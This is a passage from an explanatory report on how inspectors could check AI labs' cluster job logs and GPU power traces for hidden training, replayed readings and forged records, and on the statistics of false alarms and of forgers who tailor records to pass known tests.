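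The sensors built into GPUs have similar limits. According to *PowerSensor3* (2025), NVIDIA's chips report a new power value about ten times a second. *Part-time Power Measurements* (2023), which tested 70 GPUs, reports averaging periods from 10 milliseconds to one second, depending on the chip and its driver. On the A100 the period is 25 milliseconds, so ten values a second would cover only a quarter of the time. One driver version shortened the period on some chips from one second to a tenth of a second, and later versions changed it back. A routine driver update could therefore make a genuine trace suddenly rougher or smoother.

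Rounding removes small variations. If a program records utilization in whole percentages, a busy chip may read 100 for hours, so long runs of identical values are normal. Kimpson and colleagues measured one A100 training by itself and found that its power draw of about 370 watts varied by only a few watts with each step. Rounding to the nearest 10 watts would erase most of that variation.

The table shows roughly what an inspector could expect to see at three sampling rates if the instrument does little averaging.

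| Feature of training | Timing | 10 readings a second | 1 reading a second | 1 reading every 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute and communication cycle | About a second to tens of seconds | Visible | Distorted if fast | Lost or distorted |
| Drift of the cycle | Seconds to hours | Visible | Partly visible | Lost |
| Checkpoint dips | Every 1.4 to 3.3 hours on the Korean cluster | Visible | Visible | Visible if long enough |
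| Restarts after faults | Tens of minutes | Visible | Visible | Visible |

The Korean cluster's monitoring programs took a reading every 30 seconds. A lab with similar settings could honestly say it has no record of the second-by-second cycle.

### How well can software recognize training?

Four studies from 2026 tested whether these patterns are distinctive enough to identify what a chip is doing. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari) used the counters built into the chips. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp) used a probe clamped around a GPU's power cable. Kimpson and colleagues simulated an electricity meter for a whole facility, and a later study by Kimpson examined a single GPU.

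| Study | Signal | Hardware | Readings per second | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine on-chip counters | Nine GPU types | 1 | 98.2% accuracy at telling training from other work |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Supply current | One H200 | 10 million | 97% accuracy at separating training, inference and non-AI work |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Facility power draw | None (simulated) | 20 | At least 96% of undisguised training detected, with 1% false alarms |
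| Kimpson | Supply current | One H200 | 200,000 | All 188 training episodes detected, with one false alarm in 8.8 hours |

Rahman and Tajdari's counters are too slow to follow a one-second cycle, but they also record temperature and memory use. The classifier also used total energy, calculated from the power readings. Training takes about three times as much computation per token as inference, because it also computes how to adjust the model. A classifier trained on eight of the nine GPU types was at least 99.4 percent accurate on the ninth. Classifiers trained on only one type did much worse on some of the others, so an inspector would need examples from varied hardware.

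The 1,404 runs lasted less than three minutes on average and used at most eight GPUs, so they show little about checkpoints, restarts or drift over days. The false-alarm rate was about 3 percent. If that rate held for every half-minute of activity, a chip that only served models would set off about 88 false alarms a day.

Gargiulo and Kulp found that the clearest sign of training was the optimizer update, when the software adjusts the model's parameters. Memory speed limits this operation, so the chip's power draw dips briefly. The classifier reached 97 percent on language models it had not seen before. It did almost as well with only one in every 256 readings, or about 39,000 a second, which is still far more than any cluster log would contain. The study used a single GPU that repeated one task throughout each five-second recording. Every training recording included at least one full update,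 whereas a five-second sample of a real job might contain none.

Kimpson and colleagues had to find a cycle that drifts. Their program divides five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames and measures how strongly each frequency stands out in each frame. It then looks for the path through the frames with the highest score:

score = average over frames of (contrast of the chosen frequency − penalty for changing frequency)

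Training leaves a strong line that the path can follow, while ordinary inference leaves only scattered peaks. When the frequency of the simulated cycle wandered by about 0.4 cycles per second, following the path detected every run, while a test for one fixed frequency detected 23 percent. Real facilities may be harder to monitor than simulated ones, and other machinery with a regular cycle would also set off the detector.

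Kimpson's model learned only from declared work, which here meant reading prompts, generating text or sitting idle. It flagged everything else, including harmless scientific calculations. This avoids having to anticipate every kind of forbidden work, but the training recordings must cover every permitted kind and come from several days. A model fitted to a few minutes of text generation flagged 11 percent of the rest of the same session and 29 percent of sessions on other days. The low number of false alarms offers limited reassurance, because only half an hour of the test period was text generation and most of the rest was idle time.

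Deliberate disguise lowers some of these detection rates, in a few cases to below half.

### Do the traces belong to that job and that night?

Suppose a lab trained a forbidden model on March 11 but hands over traces of ordinary inference from January in place of that day's traces. A good classifier will correctly label them as inference. All four studies test what kind of work a trace shows, not whether the trace comes from the claimed chips and time. Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge that their results hold only if the counters are trustworthy, and they call for separate protection against forged and replayed readings. Gargiulo and Kulp add that no improvement to a classifier can solve this problem.

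An inspector can start by subtracting a smoothed copy of the trace to isolate the noise, which is the small, rapid variation that remains. Its standard deviation gives the noise level, and its spectrum shows how much of the variation is fast or slow. Both should match what the sensor would produce. For example, if a sensor averages over a full second and a program reads it every tenth of a second, consecutive readings cover periods that overlap by 90 percent. Random variation in the power draw should then have a correlation of about 0.9 between consecutive readings, and a trace without that correlation can't have come from a sensor with those settings.

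Noise might also identify the chip. NVIDIA's power readings can be wrong by about 5 percent, mostly because of small differences between the resistors in the sensors. One chip may therefore read a few percent higher than its neighbor for the same work, and the difference should last for months. Nobody seems to have tested whether such differences can authenticate GPU traces, but a similar method works on industrial equipment. In *NoiSense*, Ahmed, Mathur and Ochoa (2017) trained a program to recognize 44 sensors by their noise alone, with 90 to 97 percent accuracy. Many of the sensors came from water treatment and distribution systems. The conditions were favorable, however, because they recorded the level sensors while the water was still, whereas a busy GPU's power draw changes constantly.

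Chips that worked on the same job should also agree with one another. If each chip's power draw combines a shared pattern of standard deviation S with independent noise of standard deviation N, the correlation between any two chips is

S² ÷ (S² + N²)

If a job's power traces share a swing of 100 watts and each has 30 watts of independent noise, the correlation between any two of them is 0.92. If the lab assembled the traces from unrelated jobs, the correlation would be close to zero, even though every trace was genuine. A correlation of 0.999 would also be suspicious, because it would imply only about 3 watts of independent noise.

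Inspectors can also check how the logs record hardware faults. When a machine failed on the Korean cluster, some of its readings suddenly diverged from those of the 59 others doing the same work. But the readings that changed most differed from fault to fault, even on the same machine, so an inspector can't expect all faults to look alike.

The traces must also match the job records. The 64 traces for job 481207 should start and stop with the job and show restarts whenever the scheduler recorded them. Dips during checkpoints should coincide with writes in the storage system's log, which another company may hold. On the Korean cluster, each of 60 machines wrote about 20 gigabytes per checkpoint, so the 523 checkpoints add up to roughly 630 terabytes. The stored data grew by about 510 terabytes. Deleted files could account for the difference, but storage that had barely grown would be hard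 to reconcile with the traces.

Electricity companies make a similar comparison to catch theft. They can install a balance meter upstream of a group of customers and compare its reading with the sum of the customers' meters. *Review of Cyber-Physical Attacks and Counter Defense Mechanisms for Advanced Metering Infrastructure* (2018) points out that this can reveal that some meter is false but not which one. An inspector could compare the reading from a meter on a group of machines with the total power draw their chips recorded, after allowing for fans and other equipment.

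If 64 chips have independent errors with a standard deviation of 5 percent, the error in their total is only about 0.6 percent. Reporting one fully busy chip as idle would lower the total by about 1.3 percent, which might pass as chance, but doing the same for ten chips would not. Errors shared by all the chips would not cancel out. Without an upstream meter, an analyst has only the chips' readings. *EnThM* (2026) uses simple statistics on household meter readings to detect theft, allowing for daily and seasonal changes, and reports high accuracy on benchmark data.

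### How could an inspector detect replay?

Replay can defeat many of these checks. A genuine recording contains real noise, and if the lab replays the traces of a whole job together, the correlations between chips remain too. Ahmed and colleagues warn that their noise test might miss replay for this reason. They cite Stuxnet, malware that attacked industrial machinery and was designed to replay normal readings to the operators during the attack.

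If the inspector also holds the original recording, a search for repeated segments can expose the copy. Suppose a busy chip's readings, rounded to whole watts, vary independently with a standard deviation of 5 watts. Two unrelated readings then match about 5.6 percent of the time, and 20 in a row match with a probability of about 1 in 10^25. Six months of readings taken once a second contain about 10^14 pairs of starting points, so even one match of that length would be very strong evidence of copying. The same search would find many coincidental matches in idle periods, where rounded readings barely change, so matches in unusual stretches are the most informative, as with duplicates in scientific data.

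Small alterations to a copied segment would prevent an exact match, but an analyst can look for high correlations instead. The highest correlation expected by chance among all pairs of unrelated ten-minute segments in that trace is about 0.33. A copy with as much added noise as the original contained would still have a correlation of 0.71 with it. The analyst must first remove the regular training cycle, because it can make two genuine stretches of the same job look very similar. The detectors that Nguyen and colleagues tried on replayed training records did hardly better than guessing, but they scored how unusual each run looked and did not search for a record it could have been copied from.

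Without the original, an inspector needs something in the trace that depends on the date. Temperature is one candidate, since training speed shifts slightly with it over the day and outside weather records are easy to obtain. Another is the frequency of the electricity grid, which fluctuates slightly as supply and demand change. *A Study on Smart Online Frame Forging Attacks against Video Surveillance System* (2019) explains that these fluctuations are similar across a grid and show up in audio and video recordings, so analysts can use them to check when and where a recording was made. One power reading a second would miss the fluctuations, but a meter that recorded the incoming alternating current in detail could capture them. This seems to be untested as a way of dating data-center traces.

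Experiments on industrial equipment suggest that passive checks vary widely in reliability. *Time Constant* (2024) describes a method that learns how quickly devices such as valves respond to commands. It detected between 17 and 100 percent of attacks, depending on their type. When the experimenters swapped the readings of two sensors, which resembles presenting one chip's trace as another's, it detected the swap only 31 percent of the time. To catch replayed readings, they added a delay to the equipment's operation as a watermark, which should appear in live readings but not in an old recording. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test detected the replay when the delay was longer than 35 seconds.

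Inspectors inside a lab could do something similar by asking staff to pause a job briefly at a random moment. Live traces should show the pause almost at once, while a replayed recording would not. But this test cannot authenticate the six months of traces that the lab recorded before the inspectors arrived.

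## How often would honest logs fail, and what would a failure prove?

Genuine job logs contain many records that look false. The best-documented examples come from the Parallel Workloads Archive, a public collection of logs from supercomputers and other shared clusters. *Experience with using the Parallel Workloads Archive* (Feitelson, Tsafrir and Krakov, 2014) describes defects in logs recorded between 1993 and 2012. The archive's maintainers left out some other logs that were much worse.

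| Log | Jobs | Defect | Records affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSC cluster | 80,714 | More processor time than the run time allows | 27,596 (34%) |
| LANL CM5 | 201,387 | Ran at least a minute longer than requested | 36,198 (18%) |
| CEA Curie | 773,138 | Received more processors than requested | 105,019 (14%) |
| ANL Intrepid | 68,936 | Ran at least a minute longer than requested | 9,096 (13%) |
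| SHARCNET | 1,195,242 | No end time | 12,389 (1%) |
| SDSC Datastar | 96,089 | Ended at least a minute before it started | 87 (0.1%) |
| MetaCentrum | 103,656 | Succeeded without using any memory | 8 (0.01%) |

Some of these oddities are harmless. On Intrepid, a supercomputer at Argonne National Laboratory, 45 percent of jobs received more processors than their users requested. According to the Parallel Workloads Archive's *ANL Intrepid*, the scheduler could assign processors only in blocks of certain sizes, and a job that needed extra memory had to take the processors attached to that memory. The archive gives no reason for the 9,096 jobs that ran too long.

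The number of defects also depends on how an analyst counts them. In a log from the San Diego Supercomputer Center, 4,291 jobs ran longer than requested, but only 463 of them by more than a minute. Another 5,831 records had no start time. When Feitelson and colleagues filled in the submission time, the number of jobs that overran by more than a minute rose to 2,284, because this counted waiting time as run time.

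In nearly all the logs, the running jobs sometimes use more processors than the machine has, which is physically impossible. The scheduler may have recorded an end time a few seconds late, or logged a job that never ran. In about half of the logs, deleting a few jobs, usually 1 or 2 percent, would remove the excess. An inspector who adds up the processors in use should therefore expect some excess and check whether it is more than honest recording would produce.

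Newer logs have similar problems. If Slurm loses track of how a job ended, its database shows the job as still running. The *sacctmgr* manual page from SchedMD, Slurm's developer, describes the standard repair, which marks the job as completed and normally sets its end time equal to its start time. A job that ran for days then appears to have lasted zero seconds. *Jobs that have completed show up as runaway jobs?*, a SchedMD support ticket about a bug that could lose such records, gives correcting the database by hand as the alternative. An honest administrator may therefore have edited the records that an inspector is testing.

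At CC-IN2P3, Cochard and Simon found 116 jobs logged as starting up to an hour before they were eligible, because of a reporting bug. A new operating system also inflated the recorded memory use of 14.6 million jobs, a third of the year's total. The false value often equaled the memory allocated to the job, a pattern that might look fabricated.

Utilization traces are no cleaner. Analysts of the Perlmutter supercomputer discard readings above 100 percent, according to *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data* (2025). Lin and colleagues could analyze only 38.2 percent of the training jobs recorded at ByteDance, and corrupt traces ruled out about 11 percent of all the recorded jobs. On MIT's TX-Gaia cluster, the GPU timestamps were in US Eastern time, and *Grid-Oriented Probabilistic Load Forecasting for AI Data Centers* (2026) converted them to universal time.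 After the conversion, the number of GPUs with traces closely matched the number the scheduler had assigned. Without it, each trace would have appeared to start four or five hours before its job.

Alibaba's public log has a gap that looks much more like deletion. *Beyond Scalar Flexibility* (Li, 2026) could match only 47.1 percent of 77.8 million execution periods to a separate table of submission and start times. The share rose abruptly around day 108 of 185, and from day 110 onward nearly all the GPU time had a match. Li treats the gap as a flaw in the data's coverage, not a change in how Alibaba ran the cluster. An inspector who knew only that about half the records had no match might reasonably have suspected a cover-up.

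### Altered submission times in Stockholm

One log in the Parallel Workloads Archive contains deliberately falsified times. It covers eleven months in 1996 and 1997 on a 100-node computer at KTH in Stockholm, where jobs waited in a first-come, first-served queue. According to the archive's *The Swedish Royal Institute of Technology (KTH) IBM SP2 log*, the administrators reported that they had sometimes moved a job forward by giving it an artificially early entry time.

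The log lists each job's start time and its wait, so subtracting the wait from the start time gives the submission time. Each job number also contains the date and time of submission. Suppose a job started at 15:00 after a recorded wait of six hours, so the user should have submitted it at 9:00. If the job number contains 14:20 instead, the real wait was at most 40 minutes. The archive's maintainers compared the two submission times for every job and used the later one, which changed 46 of 28,490 records.

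A test of the distribution of waiting times would almost certainly have missed the 46 altered records. They change the share of waits below any given length by at most 0.16 percentage points, while a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on a log of this size needs a gap of about 0.8 points to reach the 5 percent level. The comparison worked because the log recorded the same event twice and the administrators had changed only one of the entries. It could not show why the times differed, since a faulty clock might have had the same effect. The administrators said they had changed the times to speed up certain jobs, not to deceive anyone outside.

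### Scoring the quality of timestamps

Programs can count many of these defects automatically. Fischer, Goel and colleagues, in *Enhancing Event Log Quality*, define 15 measures of timestamp quality, each scored from 0 to 1. The measures cover missing events, dates in the future, duplicate times and timestamps that are more precise in some records than in others. The score for precision depends on how many units of time, from months down to milliseconds, are missing from the average timestamp. If that number is m,

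score = (1 − m/6)²

Timestamps recorded to the second lack only milliseconds and score 0.69. Those recorded to the minute score 0.44.

Fischer and colleagues compared the program's scores with experts' ratings of three logs: doctoral students' progress reports, ambulance callouts and intensive care. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, the first version reached only 0.08 on the students' log. One of its measures counted identical timestamps as a sign that staff had entered several events on one electronic form, but the expert knew that nobody had used such forms. After revisions, agreement with three outside experts was 0.67, 0.69 and 0.89, with the first two barely above the 0.667 minimum for success.

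An inspector could calculate such scores for every month of a lab's log and ask about any month that differs, but the scores would not show why it differs. Fischer and colleagues chose to risk false alarms to miss fewer defects, and they note that batches of events can trigger the measures of duplication. Users of AI clusters routinely submit jobs in batches, so an honest log could trigger these measures too.

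### Can a log be too clean?

If honest logs usually contain defects, a log with none might be suspicious, because a program that invents consistent records has no crashes, faulty clocks or lost messages to cause them. However, some genuine logs have almost no defects. MetaCentrum's log has only eight of the defects that Feitelson and colleagues counted. *AGOCS* (2025) reports that fields are missing from about 0.0008 percent of the job events in a log that Google released.

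Many organizations also clean their data before sharing it. The Parallel Workloads Archive's *Logs of Real Parallel Workloads from Production Systems* offers many logs in original and cleaned versions. Even the "original" files contain small corrections. For example, if a job seems to start before it arrives, the maintainers set the two times equal. They found 333 negative waits in a log from a German climate institute and changed most of them to zero, according to the archive's page *The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK)*.

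Cleaning a log can remove many real jobs as well as errors. One user submitted 57.8 percent of the jobs on the HPC2N cluster, and the maintainers removed all of them because they were unrepresentative. The cleaned log has 202,871 jobs instead of 527,371. This is good practice for simulating a typical cluster, but in an inspection it would amount to omitting most of the jobs.

A log with no defects is weaker evidence of forgery if honest labs clean their logs. Suppose that half of all forged logs have no defects, compared with 5 percent of honest logs that nobody has cleaned. The likelihood ratio is then 10, meaning that a forged log is ten times as likely as an uncleaned honest one to have no defects. If 40 percent of honest labs clean their logs thoroughly before handing them over, 43 percent of honest logs have no defects and the ratio drops to about 1.2, which is almost no evidence of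 forgery. These percentages are invented, but the example suggests that an agreement should require labs to hand over the unaltered files along with a list of any corrections they want to make.

### When the normal pattern changes

An inspector who compares a lab's log with its earlier records assumes that the cluster still works much as it did before. New hardware can quickly make that assumption false. On TX-Gaia, the average number of GPUs in use rose from about 250 to about 350 in mid-May 2021. Curie, a French supercomputer, began with 11,520 processor cores and later gained another 80,640. Alibaba's cluster also kept growing during the period its log covers, but *Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters* reports that the mix of machine sizes stayed the same.

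A new scheduling policy can change which jobs people submit. In March 1996, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory gave one of its computers a scheduler that made large jobs easier to run. By October, the share of computing resources going to 32-processor jobs had dropped by two thirds, while the shares for 64, 128 and 256 processors had more than doubled. At KTH, jobs could run for up to 4 hours on weekdays, 15 hours on weeknights and 60 hours on weekends. Users therefore submitted most of their 60-hour jobs on Friday afternoons. The administrators relaxed these rules twice in the summer of 1997, so even one year of records from one machine has no single normal pattern.

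New staff and new projects have similar effects. When a computing center at Cornell retired a mainframe, its users moved to a newer machine, whose log then contained unusually many long single-processor jobs. At Livermore, 90 percent of the 112,611 jobs on a newly installed computer failed, nearly all within five seconds, because the machine was still unstable.

The beginning and end of a log can also look odd. Many schedulers write a job's record only when the job ends. If a lab hands over six months of such records, a large training run still in progress on the last day will be missing, and its chips will seem to have been busy without a job.

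AI agents may also be evening out job submissions between day and night. They now write most of the code at leading AI labs and do a growing share of the research. An agent can launch an experiment at 3 a.m., read the result and launch another. Hourly submissions on Helios ranged from about 10 to 110 in 2020. If agents added a steady 200 an hour, the busiest hour would have only 1.5 times as many submissions as the quietest, instead of 11 times as many. Bursts of near-identical jobs would probably become more common too.

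This is an inference, since no public log appears to separate agents' jobs from people's. An old log from San Diego offers a modest precedent: a script that ran at about 3:45 every morning noticeably distorted the daily cycle. If agents have the expected effect, a missing night-time lull would be much weaker evidence of fabrication than it was in 2020. It may also be harder to question the person named on a job if an agent submitted it under that person's account.

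An inspector can allow for such changes by splitting the log wherever the cluster changed and comparing records only within each part. The dates of the changes should come from purchase orders, maintenance notices and saved copies of the scheduler's settings. If the inspector looks for breaks in the log first and then accepts whatever reason the lab offers, the lab could pass off almost any falsification as an upgrade.

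### How often would an alarm be right?

Imagine that inspectors apply a test with 80 percent power and a 1 percent false-alarm rate to 1,000 sites, and that 50 of them (5 percent) have forged their logs. The test flags 40 of the forgers and about 9.5 of the 950 honest sites, so 81 percent of the flags are right. If only 10 sites have forged their logs, the test flags 8 of them and about 9.9 honest sites, and only 45 percent of the flags are right. In general, if a share f of sites forge their logs,

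probability that a flag is right = f × power ÷ (f × power + (1 − f) × false-alarm rate)

The table shows the results for a power of 80 percent. The last column uses the false-alarm rate from the lung-disease trial with planted forgeries.

| Share of sites that forge | 1% false alarms | 5% false alarms | 23% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 95% | 80% | 47% |
| 5% | 81% | 46% | 15% |
| 1% | 45% | 14% | 3% |

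Nobody knows which row applies to AI labs. Few companies run clusters large enough to matter, so any estimate of the share that would forge logs rests on judgment rather than measurement. The likelihood ratio helps because it does not depend on that judgment. For the first test it is 0.80/0.01, or 80, and people who disagree about a lab's honesty can each multiply their own starting odds by it.

The values in the column are also uncertain. A textbook formula may give a 1 percent false-alarm rate, but that rate holds only if honest records fit its assumptions. The defects and shifting patterns in genuine logs suggest the real rate could be many times higher.

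### Many tests on one log

Inspectors would hardly stop at one test. If they run 20 independent tests, each with a 1 percent false-alarm rate, the chance that an honest log fails at least one is

1 − 0.99^20 = 18 percent

If they repeat all 20 every month for a year, the chance rises to 91 percent.

The simplest remedy is again the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of tests. With 20 tests, each may flag only 0.05 percent of honest logs, which keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 1 percent. This lowers each test's power to detect forgeries. A typical test that detects 80 percent of them at a 1 percent false-alarm rate would detect only about 45 percent at 0.05 percent.

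A less strict method, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged items. The analyst sorts m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that satisfies

p-value in position k ≤ (k ÷ m) × q

The analyst then flags that item and all those before it. If q is 10 percent and the tests are independent, on average no more than a tenth of the flagged items will be false alarms. This suits an inspector who must choose a few dozen weeks or users to ask about and can tolerate some wasted questions.

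However, tests on the same log are rarely independent. One user who submits 50,000 short jobs can distort the durations, the chip counts and the daily cycle at once. The Bonferroni correction still works, but alarms with the same cause are not separate pieces of evidence.

No correction can account for tests that an analyst tried and did not report. Inspectors should therefore write down their tests, thresholds and rules for handling missing values before they open the log, and could leave a copy with a third party. The rules for missing values matter because one such choice multiplied the number of long overruns in the San Diego log by five. Inspectors will still notice unexpected patterns. They can treat a pattern found in the first three months as a hypothesis and test it on the next three.

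### Calibration on periods an inspector witnessed

The best way to learn how honest logs behave on a particular cluster is to watch them being written. Inspectors could spend several weeks at the site, copy the records as the scheduler writes them and check some of the jobs in person. They could then run every planned test on those records and count the false alarms. This avoids the problem Kimpson found when hidden training contaminated the calibration data.

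Measuring a low false-alarm rate takes a long time, though. If n independent weeks produce no alarms, the highest rate still compatible with that result, at 95 percent confidence, is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After 12 weeks without a failure, the true failure rate for honest logs could still be as high as 22 percent. Showing that it is below 1 percent would take 299 weeks, or nearly six years, and the cluster would change many times before then. Testing days instead of weeks provides more data, but neighboring days often contain the same jobs and so are not independent. Combining results from several labs would help only if their clusters behave alike.

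Witnessed periods are more immediately useful for measuring ordinary defects. Suppose the inspectors see an average of 30 negative waits a week, but the lab's records for the previous 26 weeks contain none, when about 780 would be expected. Chance cannot explain the difference. Either the software changed, or someone cleaned or invented the earlier records. If the cause is innocent, the lab should be able to document it.

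Inspectors could also use witnessed records to measure how often the tests detect falsified logs. One team would falsify copies of some weeks' records, and another would test a mixture of altered and unaltered weeks without knowing which were which. Researchers have not yet published such a trial for AI clusters. The result would apply only to the kinds of falsification the first team tried.

### What should follow an alarm?

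There is a good case for using test results only to decide what to examine next. Nobody has measured the false-alarm rate of these tests on AI job logs, and following up an alarm does less harm than making a false accusation. Inspectors can request the scheduler's settings, check the storage system's records and question the people who ran the jobs. Often only someone at the site can explain an anomaly, as when the expert knew that nobody had used electronic forms. Penalizing defects would also give honest labs a reason to clean their logs before disclosure, which would destroy useful evidence.

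But further questions may not settle the matter. Six months after a suspicious job, the person who ran it may have left and the lab may have deleted the model. If test results could never count against a lab, it could blame every anomaly on a software fault without penalty. Some findings, such as a long exact match between the traces of two busy periods, are also much stronger evidence than a single alarm. Moderate findings can combine into strong evidence too. If 1 percent of labs forge their logs, two independent alarms with likelihood ratios of 80 raise the probability of forgery from 1 percent to about 98 percent, provided no single innocent fault could have caused both.

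A lab's failure to explain an anomaly is weaker evidence of fabrication than it might seem. In one San Diego log, none of the 307 users seen in the first eight months stopped using the machine during that time, although users normally come and go. Feitelson and colleagues have studied these logs for years and still cannot explain it.

For now, an alarm from an uncalibrated test justifies little more than asking questions. An alarm deserves more weight if the inspectors chose the test in advance, calibrated it on the same cluster after the cluster's last major change, and found that the log also conflicts with a record outside the lab's control. Even then, it is safer to conclude that the log is unreliable than that the lab lied. An unreliable log could be enough for an agreement to require other proof of compliance, even if no one establishes who changed the records or why.

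## Could a forger who knows the tests pass them?

A lab that plans to hand over false records can read the same studies as the inspector and try the published tests on its forgery first. Its chances of passing depend on how closely it can imitate genuine records and on what else the inspector can compare the forgery with.

### What no test can do

If forged records have exactly the same distribution as genuine ones, no test of the records alone can tell them apart. Every such test flags forged records as often as it flags genuine ones, as happened with the student who had learned to switch between heads and tails half the time.

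When the distributions differ, the total variation distance measures by how much. If F(x) is the probability that a forged record has the value x, and G(x) is the probability that a genuine one does, then

TV = ½ Σ |F(x) − G(x)|

The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that have no values in common. No test's power can exceed its false-alarm rate by more than this distance. If the distance is 0.2, a test that flags 1 percent of genuine records can catch at most 21 percent of forged ones.

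That limit applies to a single record, and small differences add up over a whole log. Relative entropy describes how fast they do. It is the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio for a forged record:

D = Σ F(x) × ln(F(x) ÷ G(x))

For n independent records the total is n × D, and a result called Pinsker's inequality then limits every possible test:

power − false-alarm rate ≤ √(nD/2)

Suppose that 29.1 percent of a forger's job durations begin with 1 instead of the expected 30.1 percent, and that the other digits keep their usual proportions. D is then about 0.00024. The table compares Pinsker's limit with the power of the best test at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, the best test is based on the likelihood ratio, which here means counting the 1s.

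| Records | Pinsker's limit on power | Power of the best test |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12% | 2% |
| 1,000 | 36% | 5% |
| 10,000 | No limit | 44% |
| 100,000 | No limit | Over 99.9% |

Pinsker's limit overstates how well tests can detect fabrication, but it applies to every possible test, so it can show that a log is too short to tell whether it was fabricated. The limit rises as the log grows and soon no longer rules out any level of accuracy. At about 19,000 records, the expected z-score for digit 1 reaches 3.

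Finding the best test requires knowing both distributions. Kimpson and colleagues could estimate the highest possible detection rate for hidden training because they had written the simulation that produced the data. Their detector came within 4 percentage points of that rate. Nobody can make this estimate for a real log, where two of the assumptions behind these formulas fail.

The first assumption is that records are independent, but records of similar jobs run in a batch are not. Suppose again that half of the jobs arrive singly and half in batches of 50. If all the durations in a batch begin with the same digit, the variance of the share of durations that begin with 1 is 25.5 times as large as it would be with independent records, and the inspector needs about 480,000 records instead of 19,000.

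The formulas also assume that the inspector knows the reference distribution exactly. If the inspector instead estimates it from 10,000 genuine records, the expected z-score for a one-point difference cannot exceed 2.2, however long the suspect log is. The lab can estimate the distribution more accurately because it has its whole archive.

Dependence between records can also help the inspector, because a forger has to imitate the order of the jobs and the connections between fields as well as the values in each column.

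### Traders who imitate Benford's law

Barabesi, Cerioli and colleagues (2025), in *Robust inference under Benford's law*, developed tests to catch traders who falsify customs declarations and expect investigators to check the values against Benford's law. They assume that such a trader gives the false values the right first-digit frequencies, but that the remaining digits follow some other distribution.

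The tests therefore ignore the first digit and examine what follows it. A declared value of 3,520 euros becomes 3.52, and removing the 3 leaves 0.52. If the values follow Benford's law, the probability that this remainder is at most u is

P(remainder ≤ u) = log10(1 + u/1) + log10(1 + u/2) + … + log10(1 + u/9)

One test uses the Kolmogorov-Smirnov method to compare the actual remainders with this formula. A second uses a less familiar property of Benford's law: if every value is rescaled to lie between 1 and 10, the values starting with each first digit should have about the same sum, because those starting with higher digits are larger but rarer. Barabesi and colleagues calculate how far the nine sums are from equal and subtract the ordinary first-digit chi-square, so the result mostly reflects the later digits. A combined test takes the smaller of the two p-values and adjusts for having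 run both tests.

They simulated forgeries of 500 values each, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. The table shows the power of three tests.

| Source of the later digits | First digit only | First two digits | New combined test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow log-normal distribution | 1% | 45% | Over 99% |
| Wider log-normal distribution | 1% | 2% | 8% |
| Weibull distribution (shape 2.2) | 1% | 4% | 37% |
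| Uniform distribution | 1% | 5% | 55–56% |

The first-digit test is useless here because the forger got the first digits right. The new test does much better, except against the wider log-normal distribution, whose digits are already close to Benford's law. If all of a forger's digits followed the law, the new test would detect the forgery only at its false-alarm rate.

A forger who imitates real data only partly can be hard to detect. In numbers that follow Benford's law, the first digit and the remainder have a correlation of 0.056. If a forger chose the two independently, the correlation would be zero, even if each had the right distribution. It would take about 2,800 values for that difference to give an expected z-score of 3.

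Rounding can make the new tests reject genuine data. When Barabesi and colleagues cut genuine Benford numbers to two significant digits, the combined test rejected every simulated sample, compared with about 2 percent at three digits. They correct for this by rounding the simulated values the same way as the real ones. Many job durations would need this correction, because any job that lasts between 10 and 99 seconds has only two digits in the log.

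They also tested the declarations of two traders whom investigators in an EU country considered suspicious. The first trader's 290 distinct values fitted the law well on first digits, with a p-value of about 0.6, but all the new tests gave p-values far below 0.01. The second trader's 2,298 values passed every standard test, but the combined test gave a p-value of 0.004.

The second result is hard to interpret because this trader dealt in few kinds of goods relative to the number of transactions, and honest values may not follow Benford's law in such cases. The later digits could then fail the test without any manipulation, and the close fit of the first digits is the more surprising result. Barabesi and colleagues do not claim to detect manipulation with certainty, because lawful business reasons might also affect the digits. They say the results show where closer checks are needed, and leave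 it to the authorities to find out whether anyone committed fraud.

### How closely can software imitate a log?

Researchers create synthetic cluster logs for honest reasons, such as testing schedulers or sharing data without exposing customers. Their results give some idea of what a forger's software could do.

Simple programs can match the general shape of individual columns. *A Kubernetes Scheduler Plugin for Cluster-Wide Placement Optimisation* (2026) fits one type of heavy-tailed curve to the gaps between arrivals, job lifetimes, and requests for processing and memory in logs from Alibaba and Google. The real Alibaba requests were more concentrated at particular values than the Google ones, but the program uses the same smooth curve for both for simplicity. An inspector who looked for the usual clumps at convenient sizes would probably notice that they were missing.

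Timing is harder to imitate, because real jobs arrive in bursts. *FAIR-Compute* (2026) reports that demand on Anvil, an American academic supercomputer, is concentrated in working hours and in a few accounts, and treats both features as essential to any realistic imitation. *FineServe* (2026) generated artificial requests to language models and compared them with real ones in batches of 1,000. The number of requests per second had similar peaks and fluctuations, but the comparison relied on graphs, and the generator is not designed to reproduce the exact sequence.

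More advanced programs also learn how jobs depend on one another. Bergsma, Zeyl and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Complex, Realistic Cloud Workloads using Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained a neural network to generate batches of arrivals, then the resources each job requested, and then its lifetime, taking correlations between jobs into account. Comparing a log's order with shuffled versions might therefore expose a forger who drew each lifetime independently, but not one who used software like this.

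Researchers have done similar work on utilization traces. *Using GANs for Sharing Networked Time Series Data* (2019) introduced DoppelGANger, which generates time series such as the processor use of jobs on a Google cluster. It is a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one neural network produces artificial data, another tries to distinguish them from real data, and both improve through the competition. In *Multivariate Time Series Synthesis Using Generative Adversarial Networks* (2021), Leznik, Michalsky and colleagues got promising results for server workloads, particularly when behavior over time was not too irregular. *Generative Modeling of Networked Time-Series via Transformer Architectures* (2025) reports a model that imitated two datasets more closely than DoppelGANger did.

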